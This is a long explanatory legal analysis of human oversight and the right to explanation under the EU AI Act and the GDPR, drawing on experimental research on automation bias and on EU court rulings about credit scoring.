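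The bank must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority. A financial institution that follows the governance rules in financial services law is deemed to have met the monitoring duty, but it must still assign competent overseers. Under Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a bank must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before it first uses a credit-scoring system. The assessment must describe how the bank will implement human oversight, and the bank must notify the authority of the results.

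Article 26 also requires two kinds of notice. Employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must inform those people that they are subject to the system. The applicant for the kitchen loan should therefore learn that the bank uses such a system, but the notice need not include the reason for the refusal. Article 26 does not specify when the bank must give her the notice.

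Article 26 does not mention automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes responsibility for mitigating it as asymmetric. The supplier has to enable the officer to be aware of the bias, but the bank decides how many files the officer handles in a day and how much paperwork an override takes. Those decisions may well affect the officer's behaviour more than anything the supplier puts on the screen.

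### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Some studies of this question measure how accurate people's decisions are when they have the AI's help. Others measure how much people rely on wrong advice, or how much they say they trust the system. One of these measures can rise while another falls.

Suppose a model recommends approval or refusal for 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. An officer who sees only the recommendations accepts 70 of the 80 correct ones and catches 8 of the 20 errors, so 78 decisions are right. With explanations on the screen, the officer finds the model more convincing, accepts 78 of the correct recommendations and catches only 2 errors, so 80 decisions are right.

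In this invented example, accuracy rises and the officer may well report more trust in the system, but 18 errors now get through instead of 12. The bank would have got the same 80 right without the officer. Since Article 14 is about preventing harm, the number of errors caught matters more for compliance than the small gain in accuracy.

#### The early experiments

By 2021 there was evidence that explanations could make oversight worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help, and showed only some of them how the model calculated its predictions. Those who saw how a simple model worked were better at anticipating its predictions. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information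 to take in.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to classify reviews as positive or negative and to answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, but did not make the joint decisions more accurate than showing only how confident the AI was.

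In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested a situation closer to the one Article 14 describes. Hospital clinicians in the United States diagnosed patients from written case descriptions, and some got advice from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models tended to diagnose pneumonia in elderly patients because of their age. The biased advice made the clinicians less accurate, and adding image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

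#### Accuracy of the joint decision

The largest recent synthesis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pooled 27 articles on tasks where people choose among set options. People given AI advice with explanations did clearly better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations across 4,589 participants. But most of that gain seems to come from the advice. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations across 7,706 participants, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 10 percentage points, explanations would add about one point.

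Even this may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 in studies whose methods carried a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero in those with a low risk.

Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output, added 0.11 standard deviations. The estimate for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome, was −0.02, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could plausibly help or hurt. The differences between types were not statistically significant.

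Haag measured only accuracy, so the results do not show whether people caught more of the AI's errors. A small gain in accuracy could come from better checking or from people deferring more to an AI that is usually right, as in the loan example.

#### Reliance on wrong advice

Some newer evidence suggests that explanations can make people defer more to an AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports experiments in which people made decisions using an AI's predictions and explanations written by a language model, some more persuasive than others. The explanations appeared to increase reliance on the AI, but they did not meaningfully improve average accuracy or help people judge how confident to be. Fewer people outperformed the AI with persuasive explanations than with neutral ones or none. Suppliers risk similar effects if they have a language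 model turn each credit score into a convincing paragraph for the loan officer.

Professionals also fail to filter out biased advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI, and they followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias but still reflected the participants' own biases.

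In follow-up interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests a problem that explanations would not solve. An officer may understand that a score is unfair and still sign the refusal because the bank seems to want that. The published summaries do not report a test of explanations.

Neither practice with a system nor an explanation of how it works guarantees that people will catch its errors. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. The same article also gives examples of successful oversight, including child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

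#### Reported trust

Greater trust in a model is weak evidence of good oversight, because an officer who trusts a faulty model has less reason to check it. Companies often justify explanations by saying that they build trust, but *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, notes that earlier research diverges from this assumption. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging AI support by how well people perform and recover from errors, not only by their confidence and trust.

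#### When explanations helped

Explanations seem more useful when people can learn from them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies with 370 experimental conditions. It compared people working with an AI against a demanding baseline, whichever of the two did better alone. The most promising approach was to combine explanations with outcome feedback, which tells people afterwards what the right answer was.

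Loan officers rarely get that kind of feedback. A borrower may take years to default, and the bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The bank could partly make up for this by training officers with old loans whose outcomes it knows.

Explaining the model as a whole can also help. von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which domain experts made predictions for money and could hand any task to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and they handed over tasks more often and more effectively. The explanations helped them decide when to use the AI, which is different from catching its errors.

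Which type of explanation works best also depends on the task. Haag discusses a medical imaging study in which explanations of why the model gave its answer were associated with better performance and less mental effort than more complicated types. Counterfactual explanations seem better suited to exploring and learning than to quick classification.

Another approach is to make people think about the case themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that explain the system from those that push users to weigh the evidence, such as "cognitive forcing". A bank could do this by hiding the score until the officer has recorded a provisional decision.

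The evidence weakens the argument that Article 14 generally requires reasons for each score. It also means a supplier cannot show that oversight is effective just by displaying a list of reasons. But the phone-bill example is still a good argument for giving officers reasons when they have information the model lacks. Participants in experiments often see only the data the model used, so the studies may underestimate how useful explanations are to an officer who has a letter from the phone company on file.

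### How to test whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists and experiments as ways to test compliance. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether a bank has told its officers about automation bias, trained them on the model's limits and given them a stop button. In an experiment, officers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the officers noticed wrong outputs and overrode them correctly.

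Checklists take little effort to use and can be detailed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions on Article 14 for hiring software, including whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust rankings outside predefined exceptional cases. These questions would identify a system that made oversight impossible. But a checklist cannot show that oversight reduces harm, because a bank could answer every question correctly while its officers approved every wrong score.

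Experiments measure what matters, but they need time and expertise, and Langer and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other settings. It is also unclear when to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. The researchers suggest combining the approaches, perhaps by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. They add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best possible one.

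#### Spain's planted errors

In its guide to human oversight, Spain's regulator AESIA (2025) suggests that suppliers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The bank would use it only in a test environment, before launch and in training, and analyse how officers respond. In one of the guide's examples, the system proposes an amount of welfare aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice and correct the mistake.

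This tests whether people resist automation bias, which is more than point (b) requires. Officers who expect planted errors will probably look harder than usual, so a good result may overstate their usual vigilance, but a bad result would be hard to dismiss.

The bank could also test explanations by taking old applications with known outcomes, planting errors in some of the scores, and showing explanations to only half the officers. It should count both the errors they catch and the correct scores they wrongly override, since an officer who overrides everything would catch every error. A single bank could not detect an average effect as small as Haag's, because that would normally take about 1,900 officers in each group. But it would need far fewer to discover that its officers miss most of the planted errors.

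Other parts of AESIA's guide are less well supported. For point (c), it recommends moving from general to specific information, adapting the language to the user and using counterfactuals. Adapting the language is sensible, but Haag found no sign that counterfactuals make decisions more accurate. The guide also usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, which goes beyond the text of Article 14.

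#### The draft European standard

DIN published the human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry open until 7 October. Its contents follow Article 14 closely, with clauses on interpreting outputs, training material, and functions to disregard, override or reverse an output. The table of contents in DIN's edition also lists "Testing for automation bias" separately from awareness of it. A test requirement would go beyond the Act's wording, especially if the final standard requires trials with people rather than accepting a written questionnaire. An international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, also covers human oversight but offers only guidance, as indicated by its title, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (DIN, 2025).

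According to BSI, the British standards body, prEN 18229-3 is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It could still affect a bank that buys its credit model, because the draft also covers oversight measures that the supplier specifies for the deployer. If a supplier included a planted-error test in the instructions for use, the bank would probably have to run it under Article 26(1), though it could decide how to organise the test.

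## The affected person's right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 gives the applicant for the kitchen loan the right to ask the bank to explain its refusal, whereas Articles 13 and 14 serve the bank and its staff. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such right. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission trusted testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrong decisions, and apparently expected existing law to provide redress for the rest. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) traces the article to an amendment that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 and the legislators took up in their final negotiations.

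A private company does not normally have to give reasons for turning a customer away. Dirutigliano and Baldini argue that using AI should change this because models rely on statistical correlations, some of which nobody would guess. They cite a finding that dog owners tend to be less creditworthy. An applicant can imagine why a bank manager might worry about her debts, and can argue back, but she cannot contest a factor that would never occur to her. This is a good argument for explaining opaque models but a weaker one for explaining a simple scorecard, and Article 86 does not distinguish between the two.

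### When the right applies

The right to an explanation in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) applies only when a deployer has made a decision about a person based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

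The most detailed guidance on these conditions comes from Austria. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), which the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for the social affairs ministry, is a manual for businesses. A companion manual with the same title is for consumers. Neither is binding, and both predate the 2026 amendment.

In our example the bank runs the model and refuses the loan, so it is clearly the deployer. It is less clear who the deployer is if a credit reference agency runs the model and sells the bank a score, because the agency uses the system but the bank makes the decision. The Research Institute suggests treating the score as a decision in its own right, so that the applicant can ask the agency for an explanation. She can find out which agency it was by making a data access request to the bank. But the agency can explain only the score, not why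 the bank chose its cut-off.

The decision must rely on the system's output, but a person can still make the final choice, so the loan officer's signature does not remove the applicant's right. If the officer had refused because of a forged payslip, without relying on the score, Article 86 would not apply. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, says the right covers decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. Article 86 does not contain that word, which could exclude cases in which a score was one of several real factors.

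The Research Institute defines a legal effect as creating, ending or adjusting a legal position, and presumes that only negative effects count. Cancelling an existing loan clearly qualifies. Refusing an application leaves the applicant's legal position largely unchanged, so it seems to fit better under "similarly significant" effects. The words "they consider" let the applicant judge whether the impact was adverse, but not obviously whether it was significant. A bank could therefore argue that refusing a small overdraft is not significant enough.

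According to the Research Institute, it is also contested whether a purely financial disadvantage is enough for the right to an explanation to apply. The institute advises people to state in their request how the decision affects them. An applicant who suspects that her age or ethnic origin counted against her should mention it, because discrimination clearly concerns fundamental rights.

Dirutigliano and Baldini support granting the right to an explanation only for adverse decisions, since explanations take effort to produce. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. They argue that if it misses one, the outcome is the same as it would have been without the software. But that assumes the call handler stays just as alert with the software running, which research on automation bias gives some reason to doubt.

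### What the bank must explain

The applicant is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Neither phrase refers to the model, so on a narrow reading the bank could reply that its software gave her a score of 540, that the cut-off is 580, and that an officer reviewed her file and found no reason for an exception. She would then know what the software was used for and why the bank turned her down, but not why she scored 540.

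In MediaLaws' *The AI Act’s Right to Explanation*, Leiden University legal scholar Simona Demková imagines an immigration officer who refuses a travel authorisation after a search in ETIAS, the EU's screening system for visa-exempt visitors. The officer explains that the search led to the refusal and that somebody checked the output manually. Demková thinks this explanation would most likely satisfy Article 86, although it would not help the traveller work out how to contest the refusal. She concludes that the article's wording makes the right nearly ineffective.

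The drafting history supports the narrow reading. The Parliament's 2023 amendment would have entitled people to the main parameters of the decision and the related input data, but the final text refers only to the decision's "main elements". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is also more explicit than Article 86, which does not mention the logic involved. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out, the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

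#### The broader reading

BEUC starts from the purpose of the explanation, which under recital 171 is to give affected people a basis for exercising their rights. These include the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether anything went wrong. BEUC also relies on a 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's "meaningful information" similarly. The comparison helps, but BEUC overstates it by describing the wording as the same, because the two laws apply the word "meaningful" to different things.

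BEUC cites Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar who argued in 2019 that the information transparency must provide often depends on the rights it supports. For example, people with a right to correct errors need to see the errors. Kaminski and Malgieri later wrote a book chapter on the new right, *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (2026).

The Research Institute also reads the article broadly. Its manuals tell companies to explain:

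- the main reasons for the decision, including the data about the person and any preliminary decisions, such as a score
- how much each criterion counted
- roughly how the system processes the data, without the code
- what the system contributed, whether its influence was low, medium or high, and what people did
- the most important consequences for the person

BEUC thinks the explanation should also help people spot breaches of the Act itself, such as ineffective oversight or biased data. This seems to go beyond "the main elements of the decision". A bank often could not provide such an explanation, because most of the information about training data is in the supplier's technical file.

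*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) also calls for a broad interpretation of "explanation", but for a different reason. Using financial scoring as its example, it argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and proposes "justifiable AI" instead. If that is right, a bank could not meet its duty just by listing factors next to the score.

#### How much the score decided

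How much the bank must explain plausibly depends on how much the score influenced the decision. If the bank refuses everyone below 580, the score effectively determines the outcome, and telling the applicant that her score was too low only repeats the refusal. The main elements of the decision should then include whatever lowered the score, such as the two missed phone bills. If the officer weighed the score against many other facts, it may be enough to report the score and the facts that counted most. The wording does not entitle her to an explanation of the whole model in either case.

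No court seems to have ruled on Article 86. BEUC has called for guidelines on it, but the Commission has no specific obligation to write any. Article 96 requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, among others, but not on Article 86.

### Explaining somebody else's model

Article 86 binds only the deployer. According to Recital 93, the Act relies on deployers because they know how they will use the system and whom it will affect. Demková objects that the provider is the one who knows how the system works, and that a deployer cannot explain the system's influence on a decision without that knowledge. For example, an officer alone could never tell whether an output resulted from discriminatory profiling. Dirutigliano and Baldini add that deployers would have to obtain the information by contract, often from a weak bargaining position.

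Article 13 partly answers this criticism, because it requires the supplier to tell the bank how to interpret the output. But it probably does not require the supplier to provide an explanation function, so the bank may owe an explanation that the system cannot produce. Article 86 makes no exception for a bank that is unable to explain, so the bank bears the risk. Banks therefore have a reason to reject models they cannot explain. Large banks may be able to insist on explainable models, but a small lender probably has to choose from what is already on the market.

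*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes explanation cards, documents that accompany an explanation and state its limitations in terms a layperson can follow. It suggests that these cards could help with both Article 13 and Article 86.

Demková would close the gap by reading Article 86 together with the Charter. Article 41 of the Charter requires public authorities to give reasons for their decisions, which they must also base on complete and adequate information. She argues that an immigration officer should therefore have to consult Frontex, the EU's border agency, which she describes as the provider of the ETIAS algorithm.

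This is persuasive for public authorities, which owe reasons whether or not they use AI. It helps the loan applicant less, because Article 41 covers public administration. Her case has to rest on Article 47 and the purpose of Article 86. Dirutigliano and Baldini offer some support by describing a right to explanation as a private-law counterpart of the citizen's right to a reasoned decision. A court that agreed could borrow the standards of administrative law.

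### Who cannot ask for an explanation

Article 86 expressly excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also leaves out systems that are high-risk only because they are products regulated under Annex I. The Research Institute's consumer manual gives medical devices as an example.

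Article 86 oddly lets someone refused a loan for a kitchen demand an explanation, but not a patient whose tumour an AI device missed or a household whose heating failed because of a faulty AI controller. Excluding infrastructure is defensible, because a system that balances a power grid rarely makes decisions about a particular person, and details of how it works could help saboteurs. Those reasons do not apply to a diagnosis, which is about one person, who may have good reason to contest it. The patient has to rely on other law, such as national rules on what doctors must tell their patients.

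Article 86 still covers some safety-critical systems. Annex III lists software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, which may also be a medical device. The European Parliament and Council anticipated overlaps between the annexes in recital 18 of the 2026 amendment, which deals with how to assess such systems. A patient could therefore be entitled to ask why this software gave her low priority, but not why other software in the same hospital read her scan as clear.

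A provider that exempts its system under the Article 6(3) filter also removes the right to an explanation. AlgoSoc worries that companies will use the filter for systems that ought to be high-risk. That should not happen with credit scoring, because the filter is not available for systems that profile people.

#### Exceptions in other laws

Article 86(2) allows EU or national law to restrict the right. Dirutigliano and Baldini think secrecy may be justified in selecting taxpayers for audits or in counter-terrorism, for example. The Research Institute accepts that trade secrets can limit what a company has to reveal, but not that they justify refusing to give any explanation. Since the restriction must come from law, a confidentiality clause in the bank's contract with its supplier should not be enough on its own to restrict the right.

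Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide it elsewhere, so the GDPR may displace it in some cases. Because the boundary between the two laws is unclear, the Research Institute advises companies to answer under both when in doubt.

#### Decisions made with older systems

The largest gap may come from the exemption for systems already on the market before the cut-off. Article 111(2) exempts operators of these systems, including deployers, from "this Regulation" as a whole unless the design changes significantly. The paragraph expressly preserves only the ban on prohibited practices in Article 5. A bank that uses a credit model first sold in November 2027 therefore seems to owe no explanation under Article 86, possibly for many years.

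Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. After that date, a person who is refused housing benefit could ask for an explanation even if the authority used an old system, but a loan applicant scored by an equally old model still could not.

### Has the right started to apply?

The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Recital 40 of the amendment also describes the delay as covering the obligations in those three sections. On this reading, Article 86 has applied since the general start date, and people have had the right to an explanation for four months.

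The opposing argument is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that Article 6(2) makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. Article 6 is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it does not apply to these systems until 2 December 2027, and until then Article 86 covers no systems. Supporters of the earlier date could reply that Annex III was not postponed, and that Article 86 refers to it only to identify the systems. But the Article 6(3) filter, which excludes some of the listed systems, does not apply yet. If being listed in Annex III were enough, the right would now cover more systems than it will in 2028, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

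The exemption in Article 111(2) also supports the later date. Any credit model in use in December 2026 was on the market before the cut-off, which is still a year away, so it cannot have changed after that date. Even if Article 86 formally applies, then, it seems to give loan applicants nothing to enforce yet. A court might hesitate to read the exemption so widely, because that would also release these systems from unrelated duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. On balance, the later date still seems more likely to prevail.

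There seems to be no official answer on whether the postponement covers Article 86. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the postponement as covering "the rules on high-risk AI systems", which could easily include Article 86 but is too general to settle the question. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* refers to "the obligations for high-risk AI systems", which is no clearer. The Austrian consumer manual gives 2 August 2026, but it predates the amendment. An annotated copy of *Article 86* gives the same date and cites only Article 113, whose effect is in dispute.

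If a bank refuses an applicant today, she should therefore rely mainly on the GDPR, though she loses nothing by also citing Article 86 in the same letter.

### If the bank does not answer

The Act sets no deadline for an explanation and no rules on its form or cost. The Research Institute draws on the GDPR to recommend a free reply within one month, with more time for complex systems. It also advises companies to reply even when they think the right does not apply, and to explain why. BEUC wants guidelines to make such replies compulsory, and to have deployers explain significant decisions without being asked.

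At present the applicant has to ask for an explanation, so she needs to know that she has a right to one. The Research Institute infers from Article 26(11) that the bank must tell her about this right. That article already requires the bank to notify her that it uses a high-risk system. It does not mention the right to an explanation, but under recital 93 deployers should inform people about it.

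#### Fines

The Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover do not cover Article 86. Article 99(4), in the amended text of *Chapter XII*, lists the provisions they do cover, including the deployer's duties under Article 26 and the transparency duties under Article 50. A bank therefore risks a fine in this band if it fails to tell an applicant about its high-risk system, but not if it tells her and then ignores her request for an explanation.

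Under the amended Article 99(1), member states must lay down penalties or other enforcement measures for "any infringement of this Regulation by operators". These can include fines or warnings and must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The penalty for ignoring a request for an explanation will therefore depend on the country. The Austrian business manual concludes that breaches of Article 86 carry no direct sanctions, which now looks too strong.

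The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises. Under the new Article 75c, it can impose fines in the €15 million band for breaches of any applicable provision, including provisions that Article 99(4) does not list. It mainly supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose AI models, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider.

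Suppose an AI company uses a hiring tool built on its own model to reject a job applicant, then refuses to explain the decision. The AI Office could fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. An employer that bought a similar tool from an unrelated supplier would face only whatever penalties national law provides.

#### Complaints and court cases

Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to believe that somebody has breached the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. BEUC proposes that people first ask for an explanation, then complain if the answer suggests a breach. However, the authority only has to take complaints into account in its work, and Article 85 gives complainants no right to a ruling on their own cases. Demková considers the right to complain an insignificant addition to the right to an explanation. The AI Office can also act on complaints but does not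 have to.

Because an EU regulation applies directly, the applicant could probably ask a national court to order the bank to explain, under her country's procedures. In Austria, according to the Research Institute, she might also be able to claim damages if the courts treat Article 86 as a law meant to protect people like her. She would find it hard to prove a loss, since she would probably have to show that a proper explanation would have got her the loan.

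An individual has little reason to go to court over an unexplained refusal of a kitchen loan, so collective action may be more realistic. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive, which lets approved bodies such as consumer associations sue on behalf of consumers. A consumer association might well sue a bank that ignores every request for an explanation.

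### What the right adds

AlgoSoc considers the right valuable despite its limits. The right applies even when a person plays a real part in the decision or the system processes no personal data, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not cover many of these cases. People can also use it without starting legal proceedings, because the explanation comes directly from whoever made the decision.

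Demková is more sceptical and repeats a warning from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that enthusiasm for a right to explanation can make other legal remedies seem unnecessary. The two views are compatible, since a right can help some applicants and still be a poor substitute for a remedy against the provider. The number of people who will need Article 86 depends largely on how far the GDPR already protects them, and the Court of Justice has interpreted that protection more broadly than many lawyers expected.

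## What the EU's top court says an explanation must contain

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so courts have had time to interpret it. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

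Article 15(1)(h), part of the right of access to one's own data, lets people ask the controller (whoever decides why and how to process their data) whether it makes such decisions about them. "At least in those cases", the controller must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and state the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information without being asked.

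The word "explanation" appears in none of these articles, only in recital 71. A recital cannot create a right by itself, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice answered that question in two cases about credit scores.

### When the score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender turned down a loan applicant, known in the case as OQ, after getting information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. If that were right, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

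The Court closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans to almost everyone whose score was too low. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

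The Court did not define "draws strongly", and it was not considering a bank that runs its own scoring model, like the one in our kitchen loan example. Its reasoning seems to apply to such a bank too. If the bank's officers refuse practically everyone who scores below 580, a court could well treat a refusal as solely automated even though an officer signed it. If they weigh the whole file and sometimes overrule the score, the refusal is probably not solely automated. The bank's records of how often officers overrule the score would be useful evidence.

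### A refused phone contract

In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

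In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. D&B had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", but she could not tell from this how it had arrived at the score. D&B provided nothing more after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court.

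That court found clear signs that what D&B had told CK was untrue. The score she had received indicated very good credit standing, whereas the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
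- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same points

The expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires that CK receive the inputs, their influence on her rating and the reason for it, along with enough information to test whether the explanation is true. It also asked what should happen when the information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

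### What the controller has to explain

The Court began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents in the GDPR's other language versions differ in meaning. The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest that the information must be useful, the Romanian one that it must be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish ones that it must be important. The English and German words can also refer to how intelligible it is. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be useful, relevant and important, as well as easy to understand.

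The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest an automated decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. It therefore settled the old argument about recital 71 by concluding that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced.

The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to reach the specific result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and must let the person understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The controller must explain the model even if it is complex.

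Much of the expert's list would therefore have been a poor explanation by itself, because most phone customers, unlike a statistician, could not have used it to recalculate CK's score.

The Court's one concrete suggestion was that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told CK how much the result would have changed had the personal data been different. This is a counterfactual explanation. In our example, the bank might tell the applicant that she would have scored 590 and got the loan if she hadn't missed the two phone bills.

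The Court did not make counterfactuals compulsory or say that one is always enough. The applicant would learn from this counterfactual that the phone bills mattered, but not whether the model used her postcode too, so a cautious bank would also list the data it used.

The words "actually applied" may be the hardest part of the standard to meet. They require faithfulness, which means the explanation must accurately reflect what the model did. If D&B's assessment did not weight the data equally, telling CK that it did would not be a faithful explanation. The Court held that D&B must explain how it reached the result of the actual assessment, including why that result differed from the one it had disclosed. CK could obtain the assessment itself through the ordinary right of access.

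### Trade secrets

D&B's main defence was secrecy, and the Court accepted part of it. The right of access is not absolute, and authorities and courts have to balance it against other people's rights, including trade secrets. But that balancing cannot leave the person with no information at all.

If the company thinks that some of the information is a trade secret or contains other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret of the company or a third party. The Court ruled that the GDPR precludes such a law, because the interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

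The reference to third parties matters to a bank that buys its credit model, because the secrets belong to the supplier. As under Article 86, a confidentiality clause in the purchase contract does not excuse the bank from giving an explanation, so the bank should make sure the contract at least allows disclosure to authorities and courts.

Trade secrets may cause fewer conflicts than companies fear, because the Court requires an intelligible explanation, not the full formula. A bank can name the data it used and say what would have changed the result without publishing its model's weights.

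### What the ruling leaves open

A formula alone is not enough. But the Court did not address each item on the Vienna court's list, so it is unclear whether a controller must sometimes disclose weights or factor values in addition to a plain explanation. An applicant who wants to hire an expert would have good reason to ask for them.

It is also unclear how people can find out whether an explanation is true, which was CK's real problem. When the Vienna court asked about this directly, the Court replied that people can check their personal data through the ordinary right of access. But even if the data are correct, the account of how the model used them can be false. A data protection authority can check the explanation, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs, but the person concerned mostly has to rely on the authority to do so.

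The Court left gaps in the procedure for trade secrets too. The Vienna court asked what rights CK should have if an authority or court examined material she could not see, but the Court gave no specific answer. It also did not say whether a company must approach the authority as soon as it withholds something or only once the person complains.

D&B built its own score, so the case did not address controllers that do not know how their models work. If a model's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain its decisions, a court seems unlikely to accept ignorance of how it works as an excuse, especially from a bank that chose the model.

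### Enforcement since the ruling

The Court left the Vienna court to decide what D&B must tell CK. The GDPR also lets regulators impose large fines, and the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber in August 2026. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority investigated Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022 after 171 French drivers complained. Uber said it would appeal.

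The fine is based on Articles 22 and 13, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber mainly failed to provide human review and proper information about the automated decisions. The case therefore gives little guidance on how detailed an answer to a request under Article 15(1)(h) must be.

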